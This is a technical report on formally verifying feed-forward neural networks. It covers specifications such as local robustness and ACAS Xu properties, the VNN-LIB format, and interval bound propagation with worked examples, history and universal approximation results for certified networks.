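# Verifying neural networks with boxes: interval bounds, symbolic propagation and complete solvers

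## Networks, specifications and what a proof means

Formally verifying a neural network means trying to prove that every input in a given set produces an output that satisfies a specified condition. The methods come from verifying ordinary software. Avionics engineers, for instance, use a program called Astrée to prove that critical flight code has no arithmetic errors or invalid memory accesses. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) presents this practice as the standard that machine learning should meet.

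We can hope to prove less about a neural network than about an ordinary program. A program for factorials is correct if it agrees with the definition of the factorial. Nobody has a definition of what makes a photograph a photograph of a cat, which is why people train networks for the task. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, therefore calls a proof of full correctness unrealistic. Partial statements, such as "small changes to this image never change its label", are still precise enough to be true or false.

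### The network and the question

A feed-forward network passes a vector of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer applies an affine map (it multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of constants b) and then an activation function, which acts on each resulting number separately. If z(0) is the input x, layer k computes

z(k) = ReLU(W(k) z(k−1) + b(k)),

where ReLU(v) = max(0, v) is the rectified linear unit, a very common activation function. The last layer usually leaves the ReLU out. Training fixes the weights and constants, and verification starts afterwards and treats them as given. A ReLU neuron lets a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative one into 0, so as long as no neuron switches between these two states the whole network is a single affine function. All the difficulty lies in the switching.

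The running example has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with x1 and x2 in [−1, 1].

(The two hidden neurons, on the same inputs, also open the worked example in Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, which continues with a second hidden layer.) The claim to prove is that y ≤ 2.5 for all allowed inputs. With two neurons there are four cases:

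- If x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0, both neurons let their inputs through, x2 cancels, and y = 2·x1, which is at most 2.
- If x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 < 0, then y = x1 + x2. Here x1 < x2 ≤ 1, so y < 2.
- If x1 + x2 < 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0, then y = x1 − x2. Here x1 < −x2 ≤ 1, so again y < 2.
- If both sums are negative, y = 0.

The maximum is therefore exactly 2, and the network reaches it along the whole edge x1 = 1. The minimum is 0, and y is continuous, so it takes every value in between and its exact range is [0, 2]. The claim y ≤ 2.5 is true with a margin of 0.5. The same argument for n neurons can need 2ⁿ cases, which motivates almost all of the rest of this report.

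In general a specification is a pair of conditions: a set X of allowed inputs and a constraint on the outputs, which one can write as a set Y of acceptable outputs. The verification problem is to decide whether

for all x in X, N(x) is in Y.

An allowed input whose output falls outside Y is a counterexample.

Why not simply test? Suppose somebody adds three neurons to the running example, so that the output gains the term

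2000 · [ReLU(x1 − 0.5) − 2·ReLU(x1 − 0.501) + ReLU(x1 − 0.502)].

This term is a narrow spike, zero except for x1 between 0.5 and 0.502, and it reaches 2 at x1 = 0.501. Testing every pair of inputs on a grid with spacing 0.01 takes 40,401 tests, and all of them pass because none lands on the spike. But the output at x1 = 0.501, x2 = 0 is 3.002. A finer grid would catch this spike but would still miss a thinner one.

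An earlier procedure for certifying an aircraft collision-avoidance system tested it in 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) judged this insufficient for a version built from neural networks, because a continuous function can misbehave between the simulated points. A computer can represent only finitely many inputs, but five inputs stored as 32-bit numbers allow up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, too many to test one by one. Under an international standard (ISO/IEC, 2023), statistics can demonstrate that a network is robust, but proving it requires some form of formal analysis.

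### Three specifications

By far the most studied specification is local robustness: all inputs within a given distance of one input receive the same class. Take a classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with one input per pixel (784 of them) and one output score per digit, the highest score being the answer. For an image x that the network labels 7 and a distance ε, the specification is

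for all x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i: N₇(x′) > Nⱼ(x′) for each of the nine other digits j.

Each pixel ranges over its own interval, so the set of allowed inputs is a box, meaning a product of intervals, one for each variable. To define robustness, Katz and colleagues compare the label of x′ with the label that the network gives to x, whereas Kwiatkowska and Zhang compare it with the true label. A network that labels a 7 as a 1 throughout the box is therefore robust under the first definition but not the second. Under either definition, a proof for one image does not show that the network is robust around another.

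ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, provides richer specifications. It chooses among five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The original design looks the advisory up in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is too large to fit comfortably on certified avionics hardware. Engineers therefore trained networks as a possible replacement, and these need less than 3 megabytes. (*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) describes work on shrinking the table itself.) The system has seven input variables. Two of them, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, select one of 5 × 9 = 45 networks. That network takes the other five as inputs: the distance ρ to the intruder, its direction θ, its relative heading ψ, and the two speeds. Each network has six hidden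 layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total and gives every advisory a score. Unlike the digit classifier, the system chooses the option with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten specifications for these networks. The one they number φ3 describes an intruder straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft:

The score of "clear of conflict" must not be the lowest when 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800 feet, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 radians, ψ ≥ 3.10 radians, the aircraft's own speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's speed is at least 960 feet per second.

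They proved it on all 42 networks they tried. The three they left out apply when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and at least 60 seconds remain until the loss of vertical separation, where "clear of conflict" is presumably the right advisory.

Property φ2 requires that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory for a distant and much slower intruder. It had counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks. These were genuine, but on reflection people accepted the behaviour, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, whatever it was. The specification therefore had to change. For φ8, which concerns advisories at large vertical separation, a counterexample confirmed a disagreement between network and table that simulations had already suggested, and the plan was to retrain the network. A proof is only as useful as the specification it proves,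 which a person has to write. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) later extended the list to fifteen specifications.

Monotonicity needs a different set-up, because it compares two runs of the same network. A lender might want a credit score that never falls when income rises and all else stays equal. For a network N and an input i, the specification is

for all x and x′ with xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ and all other inputs equal: N(x) ≤ N(x′).

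The running example is monotone in x1, since raising x1 never lowers either term of the output. It is not monotone in x2, because at x1 = 0 the output is |x2|, which drops from 1 to 0 as x2 goes from −1 to 0. To express monotonicity in the general form, one places two copies of the network side by side and treats the pair (x, x′) as a single input. Katz and colleagues used the same construction for robustness over all inputs at once. It doubles the number of neurons, and they managed such proofs only on small networks. The set of allowed pairs is also no longer a box, because the allowed values of x′ depend on x.

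### Writing the specification down

Most verifiers read specifications in a common format, VNN-LIB. As Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, describe it, the network sits in a file of its own, in the model-exchange format ONNX, and the specification uses the syntax of SMT-LIB, the input language of SMT solvers. Those are programs that look for values that make a logical formula true, and their habits explain the one convention that trips up newcomers: the file describes a counterexample. For the running example it reads, apart from a line with the version number:

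```
(declare-network N
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 2.5))
```

The last line is the negation of y ≤ 2.5. If no values satisfy all the assertions together, the query is unsatisfiable ("unsat") and the specification is proven. If the result is "sat", the solver returns an input that violates the specification. Negation also turns "and" into "or", and vice versa. Local robustness requires the correct class to beat every other class, so its negation is a disjunction, which holds if some other class does at least as well. The negation of φ3 is a conjunction, because a counterexample must score "clear of conflict" no higher than any of the four turns.

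*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) states this reading as a rule of the annual contest between verifiers, which still uses an ACAS Xu benchmark. Not every document follows it, so it helps to check. Demarchi and colleagues give the condition that should hold in their example of an adaptive cruise control, which is that the acceleration should lie between −3 and 1 when speeds and distance are in given ranges. If someone gave those inequalities unchanged to a competition tool, a single input on which the network behaves correctly would be enough for the tool to return "sat", and they would mistake a correct network for a broken one.

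Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no official grammar, so solvers came to accept incompatible dialects. It also assumed one network with one input and one output. To verify monotonicity, which compares a network's outputs on two inputs, users had to merge two copies of the network into a new ONNX file, so the file they verified was not the one in use. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced version 2.0 in December 2025, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) set out the theory behind it. Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and semantics, so each file defines a single mathematical question.

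A query can now declare several networks. The keyword `equal-to` marks two of them as the same model, so a solver can reuse bounds found for one copy on the other. The keyword `isomorphic-to` marks networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a model before and after retraining. To check monotonicity, a query declares the network and a copy, then asserts that their inputs are equal except in one coordinate, which is larger for the copy, and that the copy's output is smaller.

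Every variable also has a type, such as float32. The type `real` in the query above explicitly allows the solver to reason as if the network computed with exact real numbers, which no deployed network does. Roy and colleagues admit that rounding may make such answers unsound, and prefer that whoever writes the query should have to authorise the risk openly. In the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the main track had a version in the new format, though tools fell back on version 1.0 for constructs they did not support.

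### Proven, violated, unknown

A verifier returns one of three verdicts: the specification is proven, it is violated (with a counterexample), or the result is unknown because the method was too coarse or time ran out. For φ1, a bound of 1500 on the "clear of conflict" score, Katz and colleagues got a proof for 41 networks and a timeout for the other four. The timeouts do not show whether φ1 holds for those four networks.

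Anyone can check a reported violation by running the network on the counterexample. A claimed proof is harder to check because it covers infinitely many inputs, so one has to trust the program or check its reasoning. The competition's rules reflect this difference by requiring a tool that reports a violation to produce a valid counterexample when other tools disagree. If it doesn't, it loses the dispute. A tool gains 10 points for a correct verdict, gets none for answering "unknown", and loses 150 for an incorrect result.

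A verifier is sound if it never reports a false specification as proven. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it decides every specification in its class, by proof or by counterexample. Urban and Miné recall that no tool for programs in general can be automatic, fully general, sound and complete, because the underlying question is undecidable. This result does not apply to ReLU networks, because they have finitely many neurons and therefore finitely many cases like the four above, each of which is a linear arithmetic problem that an algorithm can solve. Complete solvers therefore exist, but the problem is NP-complete and solving it can take impractically long. The complete procedure of Katz and colleagues, for example, timed out on φ1.

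A verifier's soundness depends on how it models the network's computation. Urban and Miné note that a tool may be sound only for an idealised version of a program that uses real numbers instead of floating-point ones, and they ask toolmakers to state this limitation.

"Complete" also has an older meaning from abstract interpretation, the theory of approximating program behaviour that Cousot and Cousot introduced in the late 1970s. In that theory, an approximation is complete for a property if it keeps everything needed to decide that property. For example, a record of which states a program can reach, without the order in which it reaches them, is complete for the question of whether the program ever reaches an error state, though it can't answer questions about order. In the running example, the smallest box around the pair of hidden values keeps the exact largest value of each neuron, so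 it is complete for a bound on either one. It loses the fact that both can be large together only when x1 is large, which is needed to find their largest sum. One paper can therefore call intervals complete for some property without contradicting another that calls interval analysis an incomplete verifier.

### Enclosing sets

Incomplete verifiers are fast because they compute a larger set in place of the exact set of outputs. The larger set is easy to describe and certain to contain the exact one. Albarghouthi describes this as running the network on an infinite set of inputs at once.

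The first step is to choose an abstract domain, a family of sets simple enough to store and manipulate. Boxes are the simplest example used here. Each operation in the network then needs an abstract transformer, a rule that takes a set from the family and returns another containing every result the operation can produce from inputs in the first. ReLU never decreases, so its rule for an interval is to apply the function to both endpoints, which turns [−2, 2] into [0, 2]. In general, the returned set may also contain values the operation cannot produce. If every rule includes all possible results, chaining the rules from the input set through all the layers gives a final set that contains every output the network can produce from those inputs.

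The verdict then comes from comparing the final set with the acceptable outputs Y. Suppose a method encloses the output of the running example in [0, 2.4]. This proves the specification y ≤ 2.5, even though the true maximum is 2. If a coarser method returns [0, 3], the verdict is unknown, because a value such as 2.8 may be reachable or may be an artefact of the enclosure. Here it is an artefact, which program analysts would call a false alarm. No sound method can prove the false specification y ≤ 1.9, because every enclosure must contain 2. An enclosure alone can prove a violation only if it lies entirely outside Y, which is rare because every allowed input would then have to be a counterexample.

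In papers on neural networks, the box domain and the interval domain are the same thing, with one interval for each variable, and Albarghouthi uses only the name "interval". In program analysis, Boxes with a capital letter is the name Gurfinkel and Chaki gave in 2010 to a domain whose elements are finite unions of boxes. Unions make it possible to prove some properties that can't be proved with a single interval per variable. For example, if a variable takes values only in [−2, −1] and [1, 2], the smallest single interval containing them is [−2, 2], which includes 0, so it can't be used to prove that the variable is never 0. The union of the two intervals excludes 0, which proves the property.

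## How a box is passed through a network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts from a box of allowed inputs and computes a box for each layer in turn, until it has an interval for every output. It needs only a rule for each kind of layer. Boxes are among the crudest enclosing sets, but Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, call them the simplest domain that gives practical results for verifying robustness.

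### Affine layers and activations

One can store an interval as its two ends, l and u, or as a centre c = (l + u)/2 and a radius r = (u − l)/2. For an affine layer, which maps z to Wz + b, the second form is more convenient:

new centre = Wc + b

new radius = |W| r

Here |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. The centre goes through the layer like any other input. Input j can move output i by at most |Wᵢⱼ| rⱼ in either direction, and in the worst case all the inputs move it the same way, so the radius of output i is the sum of these amounts. The constant b shifts the interval without widening it.

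The equivalent rule for the two ends treats positive and negative weights differently:

new lᵢ = bᵢ + (sum of Wᵢⱼ lⱼ over positive weights) + (sum of Wᵢⱼ uⱼ over negative weights)

new uᵢ = bᵢ + (sum of Wᵢⱼ uⱼ over positive weights) + (sum of Wᵢⱼ lⱼ over negative weights)

For example, let p lie in [1, 3] and q in [0, 4]. Then 3p − 2q has a minimum of 3 − 8 = −5, at p = 1 and q = 4, and a maximum of 9 − 0 = 9, at p = 3 and q = 0. The centre and radius form gives the same interval, [−5, 9], because the centre is 6 − 4 = 2 and the radius is 3 + 4 = 7.

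The endpoint rule for ReLU works for every activation function that never decreases, including the sigmoid and tanh. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) therefore represent each interval by its centre and radius for affine layers and by its two ends for activations. The rule can fail for a few other activation functions, such as GELU, which is common in language models. GELU falls to about −0.17 at an input near −0.75 and then rises. If the interval includes that input, the new lower bound is about −0.17, whatever the values at the ends.

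In the running example, the first layer computes x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. The input box has centre (0, 0) and radius (1, 1), so both have centre 0 and radius 1 + 1 = 2. ReLU turns [−2, 2] into [0, 2], which has centre 1 and radius 1. The last layer adds the two hidden values, so y has centre 2 and radius 2.

| Quantity | Interval from IBP | Exact range |
|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
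| x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| ReLU(x1 + x2) and ReLU(x1 − x2) | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| y | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |

The specification y ≤ 2.5 stays unknown, because the upper bound is 4. The lower bound is exact, so IBP does prove that y is never negative. If x1 and x2 lie in [−a, a], the upper bound is 4a, so IBP can prove y ≤ 2.5 for a up to 0.625. The true maximum is 2a, so the specification holds for a up to 1.25.

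### Convolution, pooling, products and softmax

A convolution is an affine layer in which many weights are zero and the rest repeat, so it needs no new rule. The centres go through the convolution as usual, and the radii go through it with the absolute values of the kernel and no constant. Zeros that pad the edge of an image have radius 0. Average pooling is also affine, so the same rule applies.

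Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each patch of an image, isn't affine, but it never decreases when one of its inputs rises. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) uses this property to handle addition, minimum, maximum and the common activations all the same way, by evaluating the function once with every input at its lower end and once with every input at its upper end. The maximum of a value in [0, 3] and a value in [1, 2] therefore lies in [1, 3].

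Multiplying the two lower ends and the two upper ends does not reliably bound the product of two computed values, an operation that occurs in attention layers and in the gates of recurrent networks. Albarghouthi gives the example of [−1, 1] times [−3, −2], where the lower ends give 3 and the upper ends give −2, so the "lower" bound is above the "upper" one. The correct rule computes all four products of ends (3, 2, −3 and −2) and takes the smallest and the largest, which gives [−3, 3]. This is exact when the two factors vary independently. If they are the same number, the result can be too wide. For example, when x is in [−1, 1], the rule gives [−1, 1] for x · x, although a square is never negative.

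Softmax turns scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. A class's probability rises with its own score and falls as any other score rises. Its lower bound therefore uses the lower end of the class's own score and the upper ends of the others, and its upper bound uses the reverse. With two classes whose scores both lie in [0, 1], each probability lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Chaining the interval rules for the exponential, the sum and the division instead gives [0.18, 1.36], which is still sound but includes values above 1, which are impossible for a probability. Softmax can usually be left out when verifying a classifier's label, since it never changes which class ranks first.

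### Why the final box contains every output

Let B(0) be the input box and B(k) the box that IBP computes for layer k. Soundness means that for every input x in B(0), the values z(k) that the network computes at layer k lie in B(k). The proof is by induction over the layers.

For k = 0 this is true by assumption. Suppose it is true for layer k − 1, and write z for the values there, so that every zⱼ is within rⱼ of the centre cⱼ. After the affine step, output i differs from its new centre by

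|Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ (zⱼ − cⱼ)| ≤ Σⱼ |Wᵢⱼ| rⱼ,

and the right-hand side is the new radius. So the affine step keeps the values inside the computed intervals. The activation does too: if l ≤ v ≤ u and f never decreases, then f(l) ≤ f(v) ≤ f(u). Hence z(k) lies in B(k), and by induction the last box contains every output.

The proof for the whole network requires only that each rule is an abstract transformer, so someone who adds a new kind of layer only has to check that layer's rule. For the proof to hold in floating-point arithmetic, a program has to round the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up.

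### Exact steps, loose result

Every step in the running example gives the tightest possible box. The sum x1 + x2 reaches 2 at the corner (1, 1), and x1 − x2 reaches 2 at the corner (1, −1). The box is also the tightest possible for any affine layer. A neuron reaches its upper bound when each zⱼ is at its upper end where the weight is positive and at its lower end where the weight is negative. ReLU maps the ends of the old interval to the ends of the new one. Each rule therefore returns the smallest box that contains the exact outputs for its input box.

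The problem arises because the box does not record how the two hidden neurons depend on each other. It contains the point (2, 2), where the last layer's rule correctly gives a sum of 4, but no input produces that point, because x2 would have to be both 1 and −1.

This loss occurs even without ReLU. Without the two ReLUs, the output is (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, with range [−2, 2], but two box steps give [−4, 4]. Multiplying the two weight matrices together first gives a single affine layer with weights 2 and 0, and one box step through that layer gives the exact range.

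Urban and Miné point out that such losses can accumulate from step to step. In the running example, applying the first layer's matrix twice, again without ReLU, multiplies each coordinate by 2 but the box radius by 4. After ten applications, the box is 32 times too wide in each direction.

### Comparing two class scores

One can't normally merge layers like this, because there is an activation between them. The last affine layer is an exception, because only the specification comes after it. To prove local robustness, the obvious method is to compute an interval for each score and check that the upper bound for every rival class j is below the lower bound for the correct class t. Gowal and colleagues instead bound the difference directly. If h is the vector of values in the last hidden layer and wⱼ and wₜ are the weights of the two scores, then

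score j − score t = (wⱼ − wₜ) · h + (bⱼ − bₜ).

This is a single affine function of h, so one box step gives its exact maximum over the box for h. If that maximum is negative, the network doesn't predict class j for any h in the box.

Suppose a classifier has the two hidden neurons of the running example, each in [0, 2], and computes the scores A = h1 + h2 + 1 and B = h1. Then A lies in [1, 5] and B in [0, 2]. These intervals overlap, so comparing them can't rule out that B wins. But the difference B − A is −h2 − 1, which lies in [−3, −1], so A always wins. Bounding the difference gives a sharper result because h1 cancels, while bounding the scores separately allows h1 to be 0 in A and 2 in B.

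The merged bound is never looser than the bound from comparing separate intervals. Separate intervals give the difference a radius of Σᵢ (|wⱼᵢ| + |wₜᵢ|) rᵢ, and merging gives Σᵢ |wⱼᵢ − wₜᵢ| rᵢ. A hidden neuron contributes equally to both sums if its two weights have opposite signs. If they have the same sign, merging reduces its contribution by 2 min(|wⱼᵢ|, |wₜᵢ|) rᵢ. The gain is therefore largest when two classes rely on the same features, as similar-looking digits presumably do. The digit classifier needs nine such differences per image, which take little computation compared with the rest of the network. Merging can't help with y ≤ 2.5, because y is a single output and the slack comes from the hidden layer.

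### What it costs

An ordinary forward pass multiplies one vector by W at each layer. IBP multiplies the vector of centres by W and the vector of radii by |W|, so Gowal and colleagues say it takes about as much computation as two forward passes. They switch to centres and radii because working with the lower and upper bounds throughout would take four matrix-vector multiplications per layer. In a layer that connects 784 pixels to 100 neurons, a single image takes 78,400 scalar multiplications, and a box takes 156,800 because IBP doesn't have to list the box's 2⁷⁸⁴ corners.

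Passing a box through a network also takes little memory. A box consists of two numbers per neuron, and a program that reports only the final verdict can discard each box once no later layer depends on it. The largest of the three networks that Gowal and colleagues trained on the small-image datasets has 230,000 hidden units and 17 million parameters. Storing the bounds of every hidden unit would take 460,000 numbers, less than 3% of the number of parameters.

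Passing a box through a network consists almost entirely of the matrix multiplications and convolutions that graphics processors (GPUs) already perform for ordinary networks, and GPUs can process many boxes together, like a batch of images. Because the method involves no search, its running time depends on the network's size and hardly at all on whether the specification is true or how hard it is to prove.

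### From measurement errors to neural networks

Interval arithmetic is much older than neural networks. Albarghouthi traces it to the natural sciences, where people used it to track accumulated measurement errors before there were computers. In the 1960s Ramon Moore developed it into a systematic method for bounding errors in numerical computations. Patrick and Radhia Cousot applied intervals to program variables in 1976, a year before they published the general theory of abstract interpretation. The programs they analyzed had loops, so the analysis needed an extra operation, called widening, to make sure it ended. A feed-forward network has no loops, so one pass is enough.

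If verifying a network means proving a statement about all inputs in a box, Thrun was already using intervals to do it in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, a paper from the 1994 NIPS conference. Albarghouthi dates the first use more than twenty years later, to a group of papers from 2018. Thrun wanted rules of the form "if the input lies in this box, the class is C", and proofs that the network obeys them. His method attaches an interval to every unit and assumes that the output falls in the wrong class. It then tightens the intervals forwards and backwards, one layer of weights at a time, by linear programming, which maximises or minimises a weighted sum under linear constraints. If no activations can satisfy all the intervals together, the wrong class is impossible and the rule is proven.

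The forward half of this is close to IBP. When the later units have no useful bounds yet, the linear program maximises a weighted sum over a box, and the affine rule above gives the answer. IBP has no backward half, which takes extra computation. Thrun tested the method on a network that modelled a robot arm, where some joint positions would drive the arm into the table. Using one rule that set upper limits on just two joint angles, the method proved 17.1% of all configurations safe. The boxes had to be small near the boundary between safe and unsafe configurations, and even 10,000 rules covered only 84.4% of the space. Thrun also found that the method can miss correct rules, because it treats each layer of weights independently and this makes the intervals too wide. IBP shares this weakness.

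Hernández-Espinosa, Fernández-Redondo and Ortiz-Gómez, in *A New Rule Extraction Algorithm based on Interval Arithmetic* (2003), dropped the linear programs and wrote out lower and upper bound formulas for a sigmoid network with one hidden layer, in the same form as the two-ended rule above. Starting from a single input, they used gradient descent to move the ends of the input intervals until the output intervals came as close as possible to a target for one class. If the output box is inside the target, every point of the input box belongs to that class. This is effectively IBP, though its purpose was to explain networks to people such as doctors. The results varied a lot. For one network trained on liver-disorder data, 64 boxes covered all the sampled points, while the average over ten networks was 6,357 boxes for about 93% of them. The search for new starting points also grows exponentially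 with the number of inputs, and the four datasets had at most six inputs.

In 2010, Pulina and Tacchella explicitly used the Cousots' framework in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*. They defined the abstraction of a set of numbers as the smallest interval containing it, and proved that a network is safe if its interval version is. They believed that nobody had formally verified this kind of machine learning before, and Urban and Miné also call Pulina and Tacchella's method the first formal verification method for neural networks. That seems fair as a description of work that set out to do formal verification.

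Their procedure used repeated searches rather than a single pass of IBP. They replaced the sigmoid with a staircase of boxes of width p. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so a box of height p/4 is always tall enough to contain the curve over that width. A solver called HySAT then searched for input intervals whose output interval left the safe range. When it found one, the program ran the real network on the midpoint of the input interval. If that output was safe, the program divided p by 1.1 and tried again. The staircase is looser than applying the sigmoid to both ends of an interval, but it let the solver work with linear constraints only.

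Pulina and Tacchella tried this on a network with three hidden neurons that predicted the position of an industrial robot arm from six joint angles. They wanted predictions within 0.35 metres of the centre. The tightest range they could prove was 0.575 metres, which took about six seconds, and at 0.55 metres they found a genuine counterexample. Finer boxes took much longer to check. For the easy range of 0.65 metres, HySAT took 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5, 30 seconds with p = 0.05 and about 27 hours with p = 0.005. It spent nearly all of that time on the search, which plain IBP doesn't do.

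A later solver, Ehlers's Planet (2017), also used intervals. As Urban and Miné describe, it first computed interval bounds for every neuron and then used them to narrow its search. Interval arithmetic was therefore already part of network verification when the papers of 2018 applied it to much larger networks. One of those papers presented AI2, a verifier that could also use more precise shapes than boxes. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that earlier papers had studied the core of IBP. Their own claim is that, with a suitable loss and schedule, a network can adapt during training until its box bounds become tight.

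## What boxes lose, and what they can prove in principle

People who work with interval arithmetic call the loss in the running example the dependency problem. The simplest case is x − x, which is always 0. For x in [−1, 1], IBP subtracts [−1, 1] from [−1, 1] and gets [−2, 2], because it treats the two x's as if they could differ.

The loss can also be described geometrically, as the wrapping effect. A layer usually turns and stretches the set of possible values, and IBP has to enclose the result in a new box with sides parallel to the axes. In the running example, the first layer turns the input square into a diamond with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). The smallest such box around the diamond has twice its area. ReLU then maps the diamond to the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), which fills half of IBP's box for the hidden values.

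Many small turns cost more than one large one. If a single layer turns a square by 90 degrees, the result is a square again and IBP loses nothing. Ninety layers that turn it by one degree each leave the box 4.7 times too wide. (A turn by an angle θ of up to 90 degrees multiplies the radius by cos θ + sin θ.)

### Width and depth

A rough calculation shows how fast the excess width grows with depth. If we leave out the activations and each layer has n neurons with independent random weights of mean zero, each entry of the product of two weight matrices is a sum of n terms with random signs. These terms mostly cancel, so the entry's size grows like √n. IBP adds up their absolute values instead, and that sum grows like n. For normally distributed weights, each hidden layer makes the final box too wide by another factor of about √(2n/π). With 100 neurons per layer, this factor is about 8, so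 three hidden layers make the bounds about 500 times too wide.

Trained weights are not random, and ReLU cuts off part of each interval, so the real factors will differ, but the practical effect is still severe. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) report that in ordinarily trained networks, only a small percentage of the images that withstand attack can be verified, though they give no figure. Training a network for tight boxes helps a great deal but still leaves a large gap in accuracy, which led people to ask whether boxes have a limit that no training can overcome.

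### The same function in two networks

How loose the bounds are depends on how a network computes its function as well as on the function itself. In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) give two ReLU networks that compute the same function, which falls from 1 to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat elsewhere. On the input interval [0, 1], IBP returns [0, 1.5] for one network and the exact range, [0, 1], for the other.

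One extra neuron does something similar for the running example. Let

y′ = 2 − ReLU(2 − y).

This clips y at 2. Since y never exceeds 2 on the allowed inputs, y′ equals y there. IBP bounds y within [0, 4], so 2 − y lies in [−2, 2], its ReLU lies in [0, 2], and y′ lies in [0, 2]. This range is exact and proves y′ ≤ 2.5.

This proves nothing new about the original network, because one must already know that y ≤ 2 to know that the two networks agree. The clip also gives a tight bound only for the full input box. If x1 and x2 lie in [−0.5, 0.5], the true maximum is 1, but IBP still gives 2 for y′. To get tight bounds on smaller boxes too, a network needs clips at many heights.

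### A network with tight boxes always exists

By the classical universal approximation theorem, neural networks can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set as closely as one likes. Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved a version for intervals. Let f be such a function and δ > 0 a tolerance. Then there is a ReLU network such that, for every box B in the set,

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ (IBP's interval for B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ],

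where l and u are the minimum and maximum of f on B. One network serves all boxes. A box can be a single point, and in that case the statement reduces to the classical theorem. IBP's interval may be slightly smaller than [l, u], because it encloses the outputs of the network, which only approximates f.

The construction has three steps:

1. Cut f horizontally into slices of height δ/2. A slice is 0 where f is below it and δ/2 where f is above it, and follows f in between. The slices and the minimum of f add up to f.
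2. Lay a grid over the inputs, fine enough that f changes by at most δ/2 between neighbouring grid points.
3. For each slice, find the boxes with corners on the grid where f is above the slice. For each of them build a "bump", a small network that outputs 1 on the box and falls to 0 before the next grid points. Add up the bumps, clip the sum at 1 and multiply it by δ/2.

If f is well above a slice everywhere on B, then some bump covers the whole of B, and IBP gives exactly 1 for it. The other bumps can only add to the sum, which the clip reduces to exactly 1. If f is well below the slice everywhere on B, every bump is exactly 0. A slice in the middle of f's range on B takes both 0 and 1, so the interval [0, 1] is correct. Errors can come only from the slices near l and u, about two at each end, and two slices have a total height of δ.

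Some of the grid boxes have to be large. If two bumps each covered half of B, IBP would give [0, 1] for each bump and [0, 2] for their sum, so it could not show that the sum is always at least 1.

As an example, Baader and colleagues take f(x) = 3x − x³ on [−2, 2] and cut its range into five slices of height 0.8, which gives a tolerance of δ = 1.6. On [−1, 1] the true range is [−2, 2], and IBP returns [−2, 1.2] for their network. The upper end is off by 0.8, which is within δ.

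Wang and colleagues count 10m − 3 ReLUs in a bump for m inputs, and found a way to build one with 4m + 2. But the number of bumps makes the full network impractical to build for inputs as large as images. A grid with ten cells along each axis allows 55 intervals per axis, and so up to 55ᵐ boxes. That is 3,025 for two inputs and more than 10¹³⁶⁴ for the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit.

The theorem shows that if some network is accurate and robust, another exists that behaves almost identically and that IBP can prove robust. Baader and colleagues conclude that when training fails to find such a network, either the network being trained was too small or the optimiser was unsuccessful.

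### Other activations, and the difficulty of finding the network

Wang and colleagues extended the theorem from ReLU to activations they call squashable. A function is squashable if it never decreases and levels off at different values on the far left and far right, or if one can build such a function from copies of it. Sigmoid and tanh qualify directly. ReLU qualifies because ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) rises from 0 to 1 and stays there. Multiplying the input by a large number makes any function that levels off this way almost a step, and the difference of two shifted steps is a bump. A sigmoid never quite reaches 0 or 1, so Wang and colleagues use thinner slices, of height δ/3, to absorb the extra error.

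They also asked whether one can construct these networks efficiently. Suppose a network has m inputs and one output, all between 0 and 1, and the task is to find its minimum and maximum output to within δ. This is trivial for δ = 1/2, because 1/2 is always an acceptable answer for both, but it is NP-hard for any smaller δ.

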